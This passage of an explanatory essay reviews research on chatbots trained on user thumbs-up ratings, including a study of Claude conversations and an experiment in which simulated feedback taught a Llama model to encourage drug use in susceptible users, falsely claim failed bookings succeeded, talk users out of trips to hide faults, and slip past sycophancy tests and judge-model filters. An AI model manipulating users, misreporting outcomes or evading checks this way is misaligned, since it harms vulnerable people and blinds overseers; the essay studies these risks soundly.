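Longer messages are a sign of effort, but Hall and Hart didn't test what people had learned or whether they made better decisions afterwards. A person who has just defended their view against a chatbot may write a lot and learn little. The experiment also covered only one topic and one conversation. It does show that chatbots can rank in opposite orders depending on whether users are asked "Did you enjoy it?" or "Did you learn from it?" about the same conversation, and a thumbs-up could be an answer to either question.

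Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people compare the styles directly. Each person had short conversations with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabeled and in random order, and then chose one to continue with. The agreeing chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

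Forty-five percent of people preferred something other than the most popular version, and a company that released only that version would be ignoring them. Letting users choose a style would serve these people better, but it would also give the majority more of the agreement they like.

### Approval in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people approve of harmful answers when they use a chatbot for their own purposes. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic and university researchers, looked for evidence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used Clio, an analysis tool designed to protect users' privacy, and rated conversations for three risks:

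| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| The user forms false beliefs about reality | Claude confirms that people are persecuting the user |
| The user hands over a moral judgement | Claude declares the user's partner "toxic" |
| The user hands over a personal decision or action | Claude writes romantic messages that the user sends unchanged |

They describe these as "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. In one pattern, users asked for the next romantic message 50 to 100 times or more in a conversation, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions on how long to wait before sending.

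Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, or fewer than 1,500 conversations in the sample. All three risks were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and risk was usually greater when users were more vulnerable.

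Sharma and colleagues compared approval in a separate collection of conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of the three risks received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. Elsewhere in the data, some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, including one who wrote "it wasn't me".

This fits the experiments, but the comparison includes only people who chose to rate. In the first section's example of selection bias, a chatbot satisfied 80% of users but only half its ratings were positive. Suppose that example describes coding help, and that relationship advice also satisfies 80% of users. Dissatisfied users still vote 4% of the time, but satisfied users, out of gratitude, vote 3% of the time instead of 1%. Out of 10,000 conversations, relationship advice then gets 240 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, so 75% of its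 votes are positive. Relationship advice, where these risks are most common, looks better than coding help even though its users are no more satisfied.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic had released new models around then, but Sharma and colleagues say they don't know what caused the increase. The mix of people giving feedback may also have changed.

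Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On invented requests, it sometimes preferred the riskier answer, so a company can't assume that its main reward will cancel out this fault in users' ratings. They add that some people may genuinely want to defer to an AI. If so, the ratings accurately record what those people want, and the company has to decide whether to provide it.

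### Training a model on approval

Unlike these studies, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on user ratings, though the users were simulated. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. A language model played the users and rated answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings over several rounds, using Kahneman–Tversky Optimization.

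They wrote four kinds of situation in which a user might approve of a bad answer:

| Situation | What users approved of | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Support for the desire | To encourage it, and even advise on how to act on it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
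| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The pleasant experience if they try it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

At the start, the model behaved well in almost all of these situations, though it already tended to agree with users on politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The model's answers varied at random, and the slightly more indulgent ones earned more approval. Each round began from the previous one, so small changes added up without the model needing a plan.

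The booking example differs from the others because it doesn't depend on a vulnerable user. Any user would be pleased to hear that their flight was booked, and users couldn't see from the conversation that the tool had failed.

### How averages hide the harm

Users probably would not all reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users in the first situation into a susceptible group, who approved of such encouragement, and everyone else, who approved of sound advice. The users' background descriptions contained clues to their group. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful desires, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

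An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose most users rate sound advice 0.8 on average and harmful encouragement 0.2, while susceptible users rate sound advice 0.3 and harmful encouragement 0.9.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.214 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802 |

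If the model can distinguish the groups during training, training will favour the last strategy, however small the susceptible group is. The company would see slightly higher ratings and good advice going to 98% of users, but with a million users, the other 2% would be 20,000 people.

Checking a random sample of conversations would help only if the sample were large. A sample of 100 would include about two conversations with susceptible users, and would have a 13% chance of including none. A reviewer who found such a conversation might treat it as an isolated mistake. Severe cases in the Claude data were even rarer, so a reviewer would have to read more than 10,000 random conversations, on average, to find ten of a given kind.

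Standard tests were even worse at detecting the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language, and training often didn't change the scores, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful answers. With 2% of users susceptible, the scores were the same as the original model's. The tests didn't contain the clues that prompted the harmful behaviour, so adding more questions of the same kind would not have exposed it.

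Paid annotators' ratings are safer than user feedback in one respect. A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, and a chatbot with a memory of past chats has even more information about them. It can use that information to adapt to a user's weaknesses as well as their needs.

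### Safety data and a judge model

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. In the first, they added examples from publicly available safety datasets to each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the public tests, though, so a company relying on those tests might have concluded that the model was safe.

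In the second, GPT-4o-mini checked each conversation and removed those it classified as harmful, regardless of the user's opinion. The researchers tried four versions, including one with a written set of principles, one with a five-point harm scale and one that trained against the rejected answers instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best.

Filtering with the judge model failed in two ways. In the conversations about harmful desires and politics, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful answers, but the chatbot still became harmful because it learned from borderline answers that had passed. In the bookings and the advice on risky choices, the judge often missed the problem. Filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking if they really wanted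 to go to New York in such weather. A user would eventually discover that a booking didn't exist, but might never suspect that a remark about the weather hid a fault.

Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably help either. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its thoughts before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A reviewer could read that justification and approve the advice. This doesn't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

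### What simulated users can show

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use real users, and that doing so would have been expensive and, in these situations, possibly unethical. They also call their set-up for risky choices unrealistic. Because they designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, their results show the effects of training on such feedback, but not how common such feedback is.

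Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users would be enough. The Claude data make this more plausible, since some real users approve of conversations that carry these risks. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment with real annotators where training on human feedback taught models to persuade people that wrong answers were right. Cursor's coding agent learned from real programmers' responses to avoid risky edits, so live feedback can also teach a model to avoid blame.

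The results held even when the susceptible users' descriptions didn't make them sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The descriptions often did, which might have made the task too easy.

The researchers repeated the training on several of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose significantly there as well. A further limitation is that all the models tested are small and old by 2026 standards. A newer model might have more resistant safety training, or be better at recognising who will approve of what.

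Tests of more recent chatbots mostly examine finished products. Lee describes a 2026 Georgia Tech study in which de la Rosa and Madisetti ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusional beliefs. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user reduced answers that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%. Also having the models check their own answers raised the reduction to 77%. This suggests that companies can suppress a good deal of sycophancy with instructions, at least in simulations. But the study didn't test what happens if a company then continues training on ratings from users who dislike the change.

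### Warmth, time and hindsight

A high rating for a supportive answer can be justified, because someone who has had a terrible day may want comfort rather than an assessment of their behaviour. In the Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026), Julian De Freitas, who led the study of companion apps' farewells, says that people feel less lonely after talking to a chatbot designed to be caring, though the relief is temporary. The psychologist Anat Perry replies that people also need friends who tell them to get out of bed or apologise.

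In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone of the replies and whether they agreed with the user. A warm, human-sounding style did not significantly change whether people felt in the right or wanted to repair the conflict, and it had no overall effect on how they rated the replies. Agreement affected all three. A chatbot could therefore tell someone they were wrong in a warm tone.

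Another study by Ibrahim, reported by PsyPost, found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to agree with false beliefs. She concludes that a warm answer isn't necessarily reliable and that companies should train personality more carefully, but not that warmth is bad.

People may also learn from experience and come to distrust flattery they first enjoyed, which a single conversation can't show. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by assigning 1,364 people to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day.

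People using the agreeing chatbot showed no sign of tiring of its agreement. Throughout the study, they found it more helpful than the other groups found theirs, felt better after using it and were more inclined to follow its advice. They also felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. In the study by Kirk and colleagues described earlier, by contrast, warmer chatbots lost much of their initial appeal within a month. The two experiments varied different traits, so people may tire of a chatbot's affection sooner than of its agreement.

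By the end, people who used the agreeing chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory. The agreeing chatbot had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others or on their intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong. Still, a company looking only at ratings would have seen three weeks of good results and no sign of the lower social satisfaction.

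Ibrahim and colleagues asked another 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. These participants valued emotional support and reassurance less from an AI than from someone close, and practical advice equally from both. Yet most people in the choice experiment picked the chatbot that agreed with them. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective selves would predict this gap between stated wishes and choices.

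*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people benefit more from an AI's support than from a person's only if they chose the AI. It also reports that using the AI shifts people's preferences whether or not they chose it. A company's ratings come mostly from people who chose its product, so those ratings may make its support look better than it would be for everyone else.

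A company could also ask for ratings later, once people have seen the results of the advice. This would catch some faults. A traveller who finds at the airport that their booking doesn't exist will withdraw a thumbs-up, and the Claude users who regretted sending messages might have changed their ratings if someone had asked. But a delayed rating still depends on what the person can see. Someone who decided not to apologise after a chatbot took their side will never see the reconciliation that an apology might have brought, and may remain grateful for the support. To detect that loss, researchers would have to assign people at random to different chatbots and ask both groups, months later, whether they were still on speaking terms with the other person.
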